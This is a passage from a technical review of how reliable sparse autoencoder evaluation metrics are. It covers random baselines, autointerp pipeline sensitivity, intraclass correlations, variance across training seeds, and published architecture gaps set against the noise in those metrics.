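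A second control shows that a steady metric can miss a serious fault. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors among the latents, which ruins the reconstruction but leaves the encoder intact. The shuffled SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing and 0.790 on autointerp, nearly the same as the original, and its sae-probes score didn't change, because these metrics use only the encoder's output. RAVEL and SCR, which also use the decoder, fell to 0.290 and −0.002.

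### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports baselines that come much closer to trained SAEs. Each baseline is an SAE trained as usual, except that one part stays at or near its random starting values. The first version fixes the decoder vectors, and the second fixes the encoder vectors. The third, "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder vector move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

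The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on autointerp, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

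"Match" is too strong a word, because the comparison takes the best baseline for each metric and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen version is level with the fully trained SAE on RAVEL but scores 0.062 lower on sparse probing, while the frozen decoder is close on sparse probing but far behind on RAVEL. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal.

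The baselines are also less random than they sound. Both versions with a constrained decoder still have a fully trained encoder. Chanin's shuffled SAE shows that sparse probing and autointerp depend only on the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the more informative control for these two metrics. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by probing raw entries of the activation vector, and only about 30% of its latents had autointerp scores above 0.7.

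The vectors in the soft-frozen decoder can also move quite far from their random starts. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, including one that represents a real feature. But this can't fully explain the decoder's RAVEL score. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, the score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

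Their results for layer 19 are more worrying for RAVEL. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and every partly random version scored between 0.491 and 0.509, all close to the 0.5 of an edit that does nothing. Low reseed noise helps little there, because a better dictionary can hardly outscore a worse one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training partly random baselines alongside any new design, which would reveal this problem before anyone ranks dictionaries on the metric.

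### What a reliable gap establishes

On SCR at N = 10, the smaller Gemma SAE averaged 0.287 and the larger one 0.174. The gap of 0.113 is more than three times the minimum reliable difference, so the smaller dictionary does score higher under these settings. This doesn't establish that smaller dictionaries are better at SCR in general, because each dictionary comes from a single training run. Another run with the same training settings could produce a different score, possibly by more than the score changes when the same dictionary is evaluated with a new seed.

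The same limit applies to a comparison between TopK and JumpReLU with one trained SAE of each, however many evaluation seeds it uses.

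## How far do autointerp scores depend on the examples, texts and models used?

Autointerp was among the steadiest metrics when Chanin rescored finished dictionaries, with a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the mean. However, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that the ten best latents on one random draw of texts were hardly ever the ten best on another. Both results can be right, because Chanin measured averages over 1,000 latents, while van der Ben and colleagues mostly compared latents one by one.

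### From a latent to a score

An evaluator must first pick latents and search a corpus for texts that activate them. The explainer then describes each latent, and the scorer tests the description.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's settings. The explainer receives 15 windows of 21 tokens each, ten with the strongest activations and five importance-weighted ones, which are drawn at random with a bias towards stronger activations. The scorer receives 14 new windows, of which two are top-activating, two importance-weighted and ten random. The latent's score is the share of these 14 windows that the scorer labels correctly.

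A scorer that always answered "inactive" would get about 10 of the 14 right, or 0.71. This probably explains why Chanin's random dictionary scored as high as 0.694. Gerasimov and colleagues also used SAEBench's pipeline, but they list ten importance-weighted windows and two random ones. With that mix, always answering "inactive" would score 0.14 and always answering "active" 0.86. Unless the list contains an error, their scores aren't comparable with SAEBench's.

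*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which are networks that predict a layer's output from its input.

| Study | Texts for the explainer | Texts for the scorer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 10 top, 5 importance-weighted | 2 top, 2 importance-weighted, 10 random | GPT-4o-mini |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 10 top, 5 importance-weighted | 2 top, 10 importance-weighted, 2 random | Qwen3-32B |
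| Paulo and colleagues | 40 activating | 100 activating, 100 non-activating | Llama 3.1 70B |
| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | 40 from ten activation levels | 50 activating | Llama 3.1 70B |
| van der Ben and colleagues (detection) | 10 top | 10 top, 10 random | Gemini Flash |

Autointerp scores depend on how strongly the example texts activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest examples are specific but miss many weaker activations, and that testing on only the strongest examples would hide this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a similar pattern without using explanations, by asking a model to spot the one text in a group that doesn't activate the latent. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with texts from the top tenth of activations than with texts from the bottom tenth.

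The corpus also determines which latents an evaluator can score. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 latents in an SAE on Gemma 2 9B never fired on 10 million tokens of web text. On The Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

### Four scores and four changes

Van der Ben and colleagues used BatchTopK SAEs with a k of 160 on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

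- the corpus: The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw: five random sets of ten texts from each latent's 100 most activating ones
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was always the scorer, and every latent got four scores. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, from −1 to 1. Detection, which uses whole texts, and fuzzing, which uses marked tokens, are measured by AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The purity score is an average precision, which is high if the texts that express the concept have the strongest activations.

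They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

Suppose two draws give latent A scores of 0.50 and 0.60, latent B 0.75 and 0.65, and latent C 0.80 and 0.90. The variance within each latent is 0.005. The latents' averages are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, with a variance of 0.0225. Noise accounts for 0.0025 of that (half of 0.005, because each average combines two scores), leaving 0.020 for lasting differences between latents. The ICC is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.005), or 0.80.

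An ICC near zero means two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of different latents. An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

The ICC also depends on how much the latents' average scores differ. If the three averages were 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 and each latent's score still moved by 0.10 between draws, the ICC would fall to 0.44.

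| What changed | Language model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
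| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation and detection scores, and changing the explainer model has a moderate effect. There is almost no agreement about which latents score well when the texts are replaced with new ones from the same corpus.

The same pattern holds for the top-ranked latents. For detection, the ten highest-ranked latents from two draws had less than one in common on average in both language models, about what random selection would produce. The top ten from two paraphrases had about nine in common.

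### Why new texts reshuffle the latents

The explanations hardly change between draws. For latent 2208 of the Pythia SAE, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations therefore don't show that scores are reliable.

Part of the problem with detection is that the test is short. With yes/no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of activating texts and the share of random texts that the scorer labels correctly. With ten texts of each kind, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation across latents in the draw experiment, so a single answer can move an average latent well up the ranking. Many latents must also have tied scores, which makes the choice of a top ten partly arbitrary.

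Average fuzzing scores lay between 0.51 and 0.57, so the scorer did little better than guessing and the scores barely distinguished one latent from another. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but the weakness may be specific to their version. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than detection did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

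Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a latent for programming syntax should score differently on GitHub code than on Wikipedia, but they point out that agreement is also poor between The Pile and C4, which they regard as similar. For simulation, the top tens from these two corpora overlapped less than expected by chance. But switching corpus also means drawing new texts, and new texts from The Pile alone were enough to eliminate agreement on simulation. Separating the two effects would take several draws from each corpus.

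The ICC can put the two changes in the wrong order of size. On Apertus, the ICCs and the spread of scores imply that a typical latent's detection score moved by about 0.11 when the corpus changed to Wikipedia, and by about 0.05 when ten new texts were drawn from The Pile. Yet the ICC, which is higher when scores agree more closely, was 0.414 across corpora and only 0.071 across draws. This is because scores varied far more among the latents in the corpus experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

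*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found much better agreement between two sets of texts. Chen kept the explanations and the scorer fixed and ran simulation on both short snippets from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of SAE latents, and ordinary passages of web text. The snippets gave the higher score for 44 of 49 latents, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. New texts can therefore change the scores a lot, but they don't always change the latents' ranking much.

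Chen also found that the way a pipeline cuts its examples can reveal the answer. Most activating snippets on Neuronpedia have the strongest activation on the middle token. In fuzzing, a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that Neuronpedia used had 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating texts, the rule scored 0.880.

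The language models show little sign of using this shortcut. In the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. SAEBench's scorer can't use the shortcut, because it is given texts without marks.

Van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary the scorer. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce feature absorption, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the scorer and found that the two models' scores had correlations above 0.81 for every type of SAE tested. Three human annotators who repeated the task for 30 latents agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. A few different answers are enough to reorder latents when most of them score about the same.

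### Does the pipeline outweigh the architecture?

To compare these effects with the effect of SAE design, van der Ben and colleagues also scored a Matryoshka SAE and a standard ReLU SAE on each language model. They then estimated variance shares in percent:

| Score | Language model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
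| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Together, the pipeline choices account for more of the variance than architecture does, for every score on both language models. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia, but the conclusion is the same. Each row adds up to about 100, which leaves no share for lasting differences between latents, so the percentages seem to be shares of the variance from the five listed sources, not of the total variance.

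Three designs with one SAE each are very few for estimating how much architecture matters, and two of the three use BatchTopK. The comparison on Apertus is also uneven because the ReLU SAE has an L0 of roughly 4,100, based on the reported sparsity, which is about 25 times that of the other two. Even so, its average detection score (0.618) was almost identical to the Matryoshka SAE's (0.619).

More fundamentally, the variance shares don't measure the same kind of change. Nobody can match latents across architectures, so the architecture share can reflect only differences between average scores. The other shares seem to include changes in individual latents' scores, most of which cancel in an average. On Pythia, average detection scores differed by up to 0.021 between architectures and by up to 0.018 between draws. These effects are about equally large, although architecture has a variance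 share of 1% and draws have a share of 20%.

On Apertus the architecture gap is much larger. BatchTopK averaged 0.700 on detection, about 0.08 above the other two designs, while the five draws differed by at most 0.005. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the architecture effects on Apertus as small, but their averages and standard deviations imply that this gap is about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap may not reflect a better dictionary, because nearly half of the BatchTopK latents they scored on The Pile had fewer than ten activating texts, which could affect both the explanations and the test.

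The corpus and the explainer also matter less within a single study, because every design gets the same ones and their effects cancel unless they favour one design. The large corpus shares are therefore a strong reason not to compare scores from different papers, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons within one.

### Steady averages, unsteady latents

An average over n latents has two kinds of noise:

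variance of the average = shared variance + (variance of single latents / n)

Noise that affects each latent independently shrinks as n grows. Noise that moves all the latents together doesn't.

Chanin's result is consistent with little shared noise. If a mean over 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of 0.004, the standard deviation of single latents is about 0.004 × √1,000, or 0.13. Each seed selected new latents, so this figure includes lasting differences between latents as well as noise. A rough calculation suggests that noise is a large part of it. An accuracy of 0.84 on 14 independent texts has a standard error of 0.10, which would account for about 60% of the variance. Rescoring one latent could easily change its score by 0.1, while the average over 1,000 latents would move by only a few thousandths.

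Chanin's smaller test gives a partial check. Using 200 latents instead of 1,000 should raise the standard deviation by a factor of √5, from 0.003 to about 0.007 for this SAE. Chanin measured 0.010 for the SAE and 0.005 for the copy with shuffled decoder vectors, which has the same encoder. Both figures are compatible with the prediction, since each comes from only three seeds.

The averages from van der Ben and colleagues' draw experiment show both kinds of noise:

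| Draw | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.603 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.601 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

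Detection scores behave like SAEBench's autointerp score. On Apertus, the detection average barely changes, even though the ICC for single latents is only 0.071. The simulation and purity averages vary widely. With 239 latents on Pythia and 159 on Apertus, noise that was independent across latents would change the simulation averages by only about 0.02.

The simulation and purity averages also rise and fall together on two unrelated language models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This may be because each draw used the same random seed for every latent and so picked the same ranks from each list of 100 texts. Much of the large draw share for these two scores comes from a shift common to all latents, and scoring more latents wouldn't remove that shift. The shift also lowers the ICC, but it can't account for the changes in the top tens, because moving every latent by the same amount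 leaves their order unchanged.

For detection, a ranking of single latents needs more texts per latent. If the noise is independent between draws, the average of m draws has a reliability of

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

To reach 0.75, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

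## Do gaps between architectures exceed the differences between training runs?

Rescoring a finished dictionary shows how much randomness there is in the evaluation, but comparisons between designs are also affected by randomness in training. To measure the training randomness, Chanin trained four closely related designs with three seeds each. A companion experiment compared four much more varied dictionaries, but with only one training run each.

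### Twelve runs of almost the same design

The closely related designs are Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and a k of 100, trained on 300 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The cut-off points for nesting the latents are not fixed but picked anew at every training step, anywhere from 64 latents to almost the full width. The variants differ only in n, the number of cut-off points per step, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A larger n slows training but covers the range of widths more evenly. Chanin chose such a small change because researchers typically compare designs about this similar.

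Each run has nine checkpoints after a warm-up period, which gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 scores for each metric. Chanin splits the variance of these scores into three parts:

- V(variant): the variance of the four variants' average scores
- V(seed): the variance between runs of the same variant, after averaging each run over its checkpoints
- V(checkpoint): the variance between checkpoints of the same run

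V(seed) is an average over the four variants, and V(checkpoint) is an average over the twelve runs. A variance share is one of the three parts divided by their sum.

Suppose there are only two variants with two runs each. The runs of variant A average 0.70 and 0.74 over their checkpoints, and those of variant B average 0.76 and 0.80. The variant averages are 0.72 and 0.78, so V(variant) is 0.0018. The two runs of each variant differ by 0.04, so V(seed) is 0.0008. If V(checkpoint) is 0.0014, the shares are 0.45 for variant, 0.20 for seed and 0.35 for checkpoint.

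The table gives the shares for 12 of the 34 metrics. The last column counts how many different variants came first across the three seeds.

| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2 |
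| TPP, N = 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 2 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 3 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3 |

KL divergence measures how far the language model's next-token probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The checkpoint share includes both jitter and real improvement during training, so it can be large even for a precise metric such as MSE.

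Chanin treats a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ. Seven of the 34 metrics exceed this threshold: MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents that are alive, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. The first three overlap, because explained variance is MSE on another scale and the cosine similarity measures much the same thing.

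Sparse probing at k = 1 has the largest seed share of all 34 metrics, at 0.71, which checkpoint jitter alone can't explain. If the nine checkpoints of a run were independent, averaging them would leave a seed variance of about one ninth of the checkpoint variance. For sparse probing, the seed variance is three times the checkpoint variance, so some runs score better than others throughout training. For sae-probes at k = 1, the seed variance is 0.12 times the checkpoint variance, close to one ninth, and there is no sign of lasting differences between seeds.

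These lasting differences may not come entirely from training, because the decomposition does not separate out the effect of the evaluation seed. Chanin measured reseed noise only on other, finished dictionaries. If all 108 evaluations used the same texts, a run whose latents happened to suit those texts would keep its advantage at every checkpoint, and the decomposition would count that advantage as training-seed variance. Scoring the twelve final dictionaries with several evaluation seeds would separate this effect from differences due to training.

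### Does the same variant win every time?

On nine of the 34 metrics, each training seed has a different winner. The nine include sparse probing at k = 1 and both SCR and TPP at the standard N = 10. Someone who trained each variant once and compared them on one of these metrics would have picked a different n depending on the seed.

Getting a different winner from each of three seeds is less of a problem than it sounds, because if four variants are equally good, this happens with probability 3/4 × 2/4, or about 0.38. Chanin makes the same point and treats the nine metrics as an illustration rather than further evidence.

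If the variants were equally good, about 13 of the 34 metrics would have a different winner for each of the three seeds, 19 would have two winners and 2 would have the same winner for all three. The actual counts are 9, 16 and 9, so the seeds agree more often than expected by chance. Most of that agreement is on the six metrics that measure reconstruction or how the language model behaves with the reconstruction. Among the other 28, three or four have a single winner (the paper's text and table differ on one), compared with about two expected by chance. These comparisons are rough because many of the metrics are closely related.

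The complete orderings show a similar split. Chanin computed the Spearman correlation between the orderings from each pair of seeds and averaged the three results. The average is 1.0 for MSE, with n = 1 best and n = 4 worst for every seed. The probability that three random orderings of four variants would all match is 1 in 576. The average is 0.67 for autointerp and for sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, 0.20 for RAVEL disentanglement, −0.20 for SCR at N = 10, and −0.33 for sparse probing at k = 1. Random orderings give a negative average about 55% of the time, so the negative values don't mean that one seed tends to reverse another's ranking.

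Chanin concludes that SAEBench isn't yet discerning enough to guide most choices of SAE hyperparameters. But we would also expect these results if n hardly affects the quality of the latents. Nobody knows which of the four variants has the best latents, and a good metric shouldn't separate dictionaries that are equally good. We can't tell from the consistent order on MSE, because adding nested reconstruction targets can make the full reconstruction worse without making the latents worse.

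### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

The 0.20 threshold comes from a simulation of 5,000 panels in which all 108 scores were independent random numbers. Fewer than one panel in 1,000 had a variant share above 0.20. But the nine checkpoints of a real run come from the same dictionary at different stages of training, and scores such as sparse probing clearly aren't independent.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the four variants are equally good and each run's score depends on its seed but never changes between checkpoints. The average of three runs has a third of the variance of a single run, so V(variant) would typically be about a third of V(seed). The variant share would then be around (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25, and a metric would often pass the bar even though the variants don't differ.

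A stricter test treats each training run as one observation. This is an ordinary analysis of variance on the twelve run averages, and its test statistic follows directly from the shares:

F = 3 × variant share / seed share

The 3 is the number of seeds per variant. With 3 degrees of freedom between variants and 8 within them, F would exceed 4.07 only 5% of the time if the variants were equally good. The F values below were calculated for this report from the paper's published shares, which have only two decimals.

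| Metric | Variant share above 0.20 | F | F above 4.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Yes | Over 200 | Yes |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | Yes | 10.1 | Yes |
| KL divergence | No | 9.0 | Yes |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | Yes | 8.3 | Yes |
| TPP, N = 2 | No | 6.4 | Yes |
| Autointerp | No | 4.4 | Unclear |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Yes | 2.9 | No |
| TPP, N = 10 | No | 2.3 | No |
| sae-probes, k = 2 | No | 1.3 | No |
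| SCR, N = 10 | No | 0.6 | No |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | No | 0.2 | No |

Six of the seven metrics still pass, but RAVEL disentanglement fails. Its variant and seed shares are almost equal, and averages of three runs would often differ that much by chance. It was among the steadiest metrics when the same dictionary was scored again, so steady scores for one dictionary don't guarantee a repeatable ranking of designs.

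Some metrics that miss the bar still pass the stricter test. KL divergence, for example, has a low variant share only because it changes so much between checkpoints, while runs of the same variant give similar values. Whether autointerp passes depends on rounding, since the published shares are compatible with any F from 4.0 to 4.7.

Neither test is precise enough to support fine distinctions. With 34 metrics, one or two would pass at the 5% level even if n made no difference. Oddly, sae-probes passes at k = 1 and k = 5 but fails at k = 2, where its seed share is four times as large as at k = 1. With only three runs per variant, the seed shares are imprecise, as Chanin acknowledges, and a real but modest difference could easily fail the test.

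### Four different dictionaries, one run each

The other experiment compares BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at k = 50 and k = 100. All four SAEs have 32,768 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens, five times as many as the twelve runs above. The Matryoshka SAEs here use fixed cut-off points at 2,048 and 8,192 latents.

Chanin summarises each metric with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four dictionaries' average scores. The noise is how far a dictionary's scores typically fall from a smooth curve through its own checkpoints.

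| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| MSE and explained variance | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| sae-probes, k from 1 to 16 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N from 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |

Almost every metric separates these four dictionaries better than it separates the values of n. The rankings from different metrics are also more similar for these four, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the closely related variants.

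Chanin describes picking a winner from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip for ratios of 2 or less, which is too pessimistic if checkpoint jitter is the only noise. One checkpoint would then correctly rank two dictionaries a typical distance apart about 96% of the time at a ratio of 1.8, and 84% of the time at a ratio of 1. Picking the best of all four would be less reliable, but still much better than guessing.

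The bigger problem is that the ratio ignores differences between seeds, because each dictionary was trained only once and the noise was estimated from jitter between checkpoints. In the twelve Matryoshka runs, the standard deviation between seeds for sparse probing at k = 1 was about 1.7 times the standard deviation between checkpoints. If the same held here, the ratio of 4.2 would fall to about 2.4 when measured against seed noise. This conversion is rough because the two experiments differ in training length and in how they treat improvement during training.

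The signal also includes the effect of k, the number of active latents. Half of the dictionaries use k = 50 and half use k = 100, and more active latents should improve reconstruction whatever the design. A metric could therefore have a high ratio because it separates the two values of k, even if it doesn't distinguish BatchTopK from Matryoshka. Comparing the two designs within each value of k would answer the question more directly.

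Chanin says that repeating the long runs would have taken too much computing, and that a single seed is broadly sufficient when the designs differ this much. Training all four dictionaries with two more seeds would have taken about 96 hours on one data-centre GPU, while scoring all the checkpoints in the two experiments took 500 to 650 hours. Using fewer checkpoints and more seeds would have tested the architectures better in the same computing time, but would have shown in less detail how the metrics change during training.

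### A gap of 14 percentage points

Some gaps are much larger than the differences between runs. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared the usual SAE encoder with one that depends less on the length of the activation vector. With the usual encoder, a latent's pre-activation grows when the activation vector points more closely in the latent's direction or is longer. Many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so the original length may carry little information about what the layers use.

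Their encoder computes, for latent i,

sᵢ = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, wᵢ) + bᵢ

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and bᵢ its encoder bias. Training chooses the exponent a. If a is 1, length counts as much as in an ordinary SAE, and if a is 0, only direction counts. One version learns a single a for the whole dictionary and another learns a separate value for each latent. The shared exponent settled at 0.258, and the separate ones averaged 0.076.

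Naihin and Stambler trained each version from three seeds on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Every SAE used BatchTopK with k = 80 and 65,536 latents. The ± values are standard deviations across the three training runs.

| Encoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7702 ± 0.0002 | 0.667 ± 0.003 |
| Shared exponent | 0.7690 ± 0.0000 | 0.808 ± 0.006 |
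| Separate exponents | 0.7707 ± 0.0002 | 0.813 ± 0.013 |

The standard encoder and the shared-exponent version differ by 0.141 in sparse probing. The standard error of that difference is √((0.003² + 0.006²)/3), or about 0.004, so chance differences between runs can't plausibly explain the gap.

Randomness in probe training can't explain the gap between architectures either. Naihin and Stambler retrained the probes with five seeds and report a spread of 0.0063. This is about as large as the spread between training runs for the shared-exponent version and twice the spread for the standard encoder, so the training runs may differ even less than the ± values suggest.

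The two new versions differ by only 0.005, and with three runs each, the difference would have to be about 0.023 to be significant in an ordinary t-test. In the first seed alone the scores were 0.800 and 0.815, so a paper with one run per design would have reported a gap three times as large. Naihin and Stambler recommend separate exponents partly because that version had the largest probing gain, but these runs don't support choosing it over a shared exponent on that basis. A fourth version, which removes length from the latents and restores it after decoding, scored 0.783 in its only run. It probably also beats the standard encoder, but its rank among the new versions is uncertain.

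### How far apart are two ordinary runs?

A larger set of repeated runs in the same paper gives an estimate of training noise. Naihin and Stambler trained the standard and the new encoder on three sizes of Qwen3 with three dictionary widths, using 50 million tokens and three seeds for every combination. The table shows the new encoder's lead in sparse probing at k = 1, in percentage points. Width is the number of latents divided by the number of entries in the activation vector.

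| Language model | Width 4× | Width 8× | Width 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 ± 1.1 | 5.0 ± 2.1 | 4.7 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2 ± 2.2 | 12.5 ± 0.7 | 11.4 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 ± 1.0 | 9.0 ± 1.6 | 7.6 ± 2.4 |

The new encoder leads in all nine combinations. Its average lead is clearly larger on the 4B model (11.7 points) than on the 1.7B model (5.3 points). The effect of width is much less certain. The average lead falls from 9.4 to 8.9 to 7.9 points as dictionaries get wider, a trend the paper describes as flat. The total drop of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so the lead could be constant or could shrink slowly with width.

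Pooling the nine standard deviations gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points for the gap between one run of each encoder. With this much noise, two equally good designs would differ by less than about 3.9 points 95% of the time. This estimate is calculated from the published table, and the noise may differ for other language models or longer training. Still, it suggests that when each design has one run, a lead of two or three points in single-latent sparse probing is weak evidence of a better design.

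Naihin and Stambler's result on Gemma-2-2B, a lead of 3.4 ± 0.3 points, falls into this range. The ± 0.3 comes from fixed SAEs, so it covers variation in scoring but not variation between training runs. If training noise were as large as in the Qwen3 runs, a 3.4-point lead from a single pair of SAEs would be suggestive but not conclusive.

Repeating the training with different seeds also can't correct a weakness that all the baseline runs share. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. An independently trained public SAE had a similar fault, so this probably isn't a mistake in one training script. But the standard encoder's probing score was 0.694 in a run with 50 million tokens and averaged 0.667 with 500 million, so part of the 14-point gap comes from the baseline getting worse with more training.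 The learning rate was a sixth of the one Karvonen and colleagues used for their SAEs. The new encoder beats this baseline reliably, but its lead might be smaller with another training recipe.

### Published gaps against the known noise

Most architecture comparisons include far fewer repeated training runs. Bussmann and colleagues trained one Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents at each of five target sparsities and compared these SAEs with other designs. Karvonen and colleagues also report an advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, including margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Neither paper includes a second training seed for any configuration.

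The table compares some of the main reported gaps between architectures with the closest available estimate of noise. "SD" is the standard deviation across training runs unless otherwise noted.

| Comparison | Gap | Runs per design | Closest known noise | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka and BatchTopK, explained variance at L0 = 40 | 0.70 and 0.72 | 1 | SD of 0.0002 to 0.0003 | Yes, by far |
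| Matryoshka and BatchTopK, absorption at L0 = 40 | 0.05 and 0.49 | 1 | No estimate | Very probably |
| Matryoshka and other designs, SCR | 30% to 40% | 1 | Reseed SD of about 0.01 | Yes for scoring, unknown for training |
| Shared-exponent and standard encoder, sparse probing on Qwen3-8B | 0.808 and 0.667 | 3 | SD of 0.003 to 0.006 | Yes |

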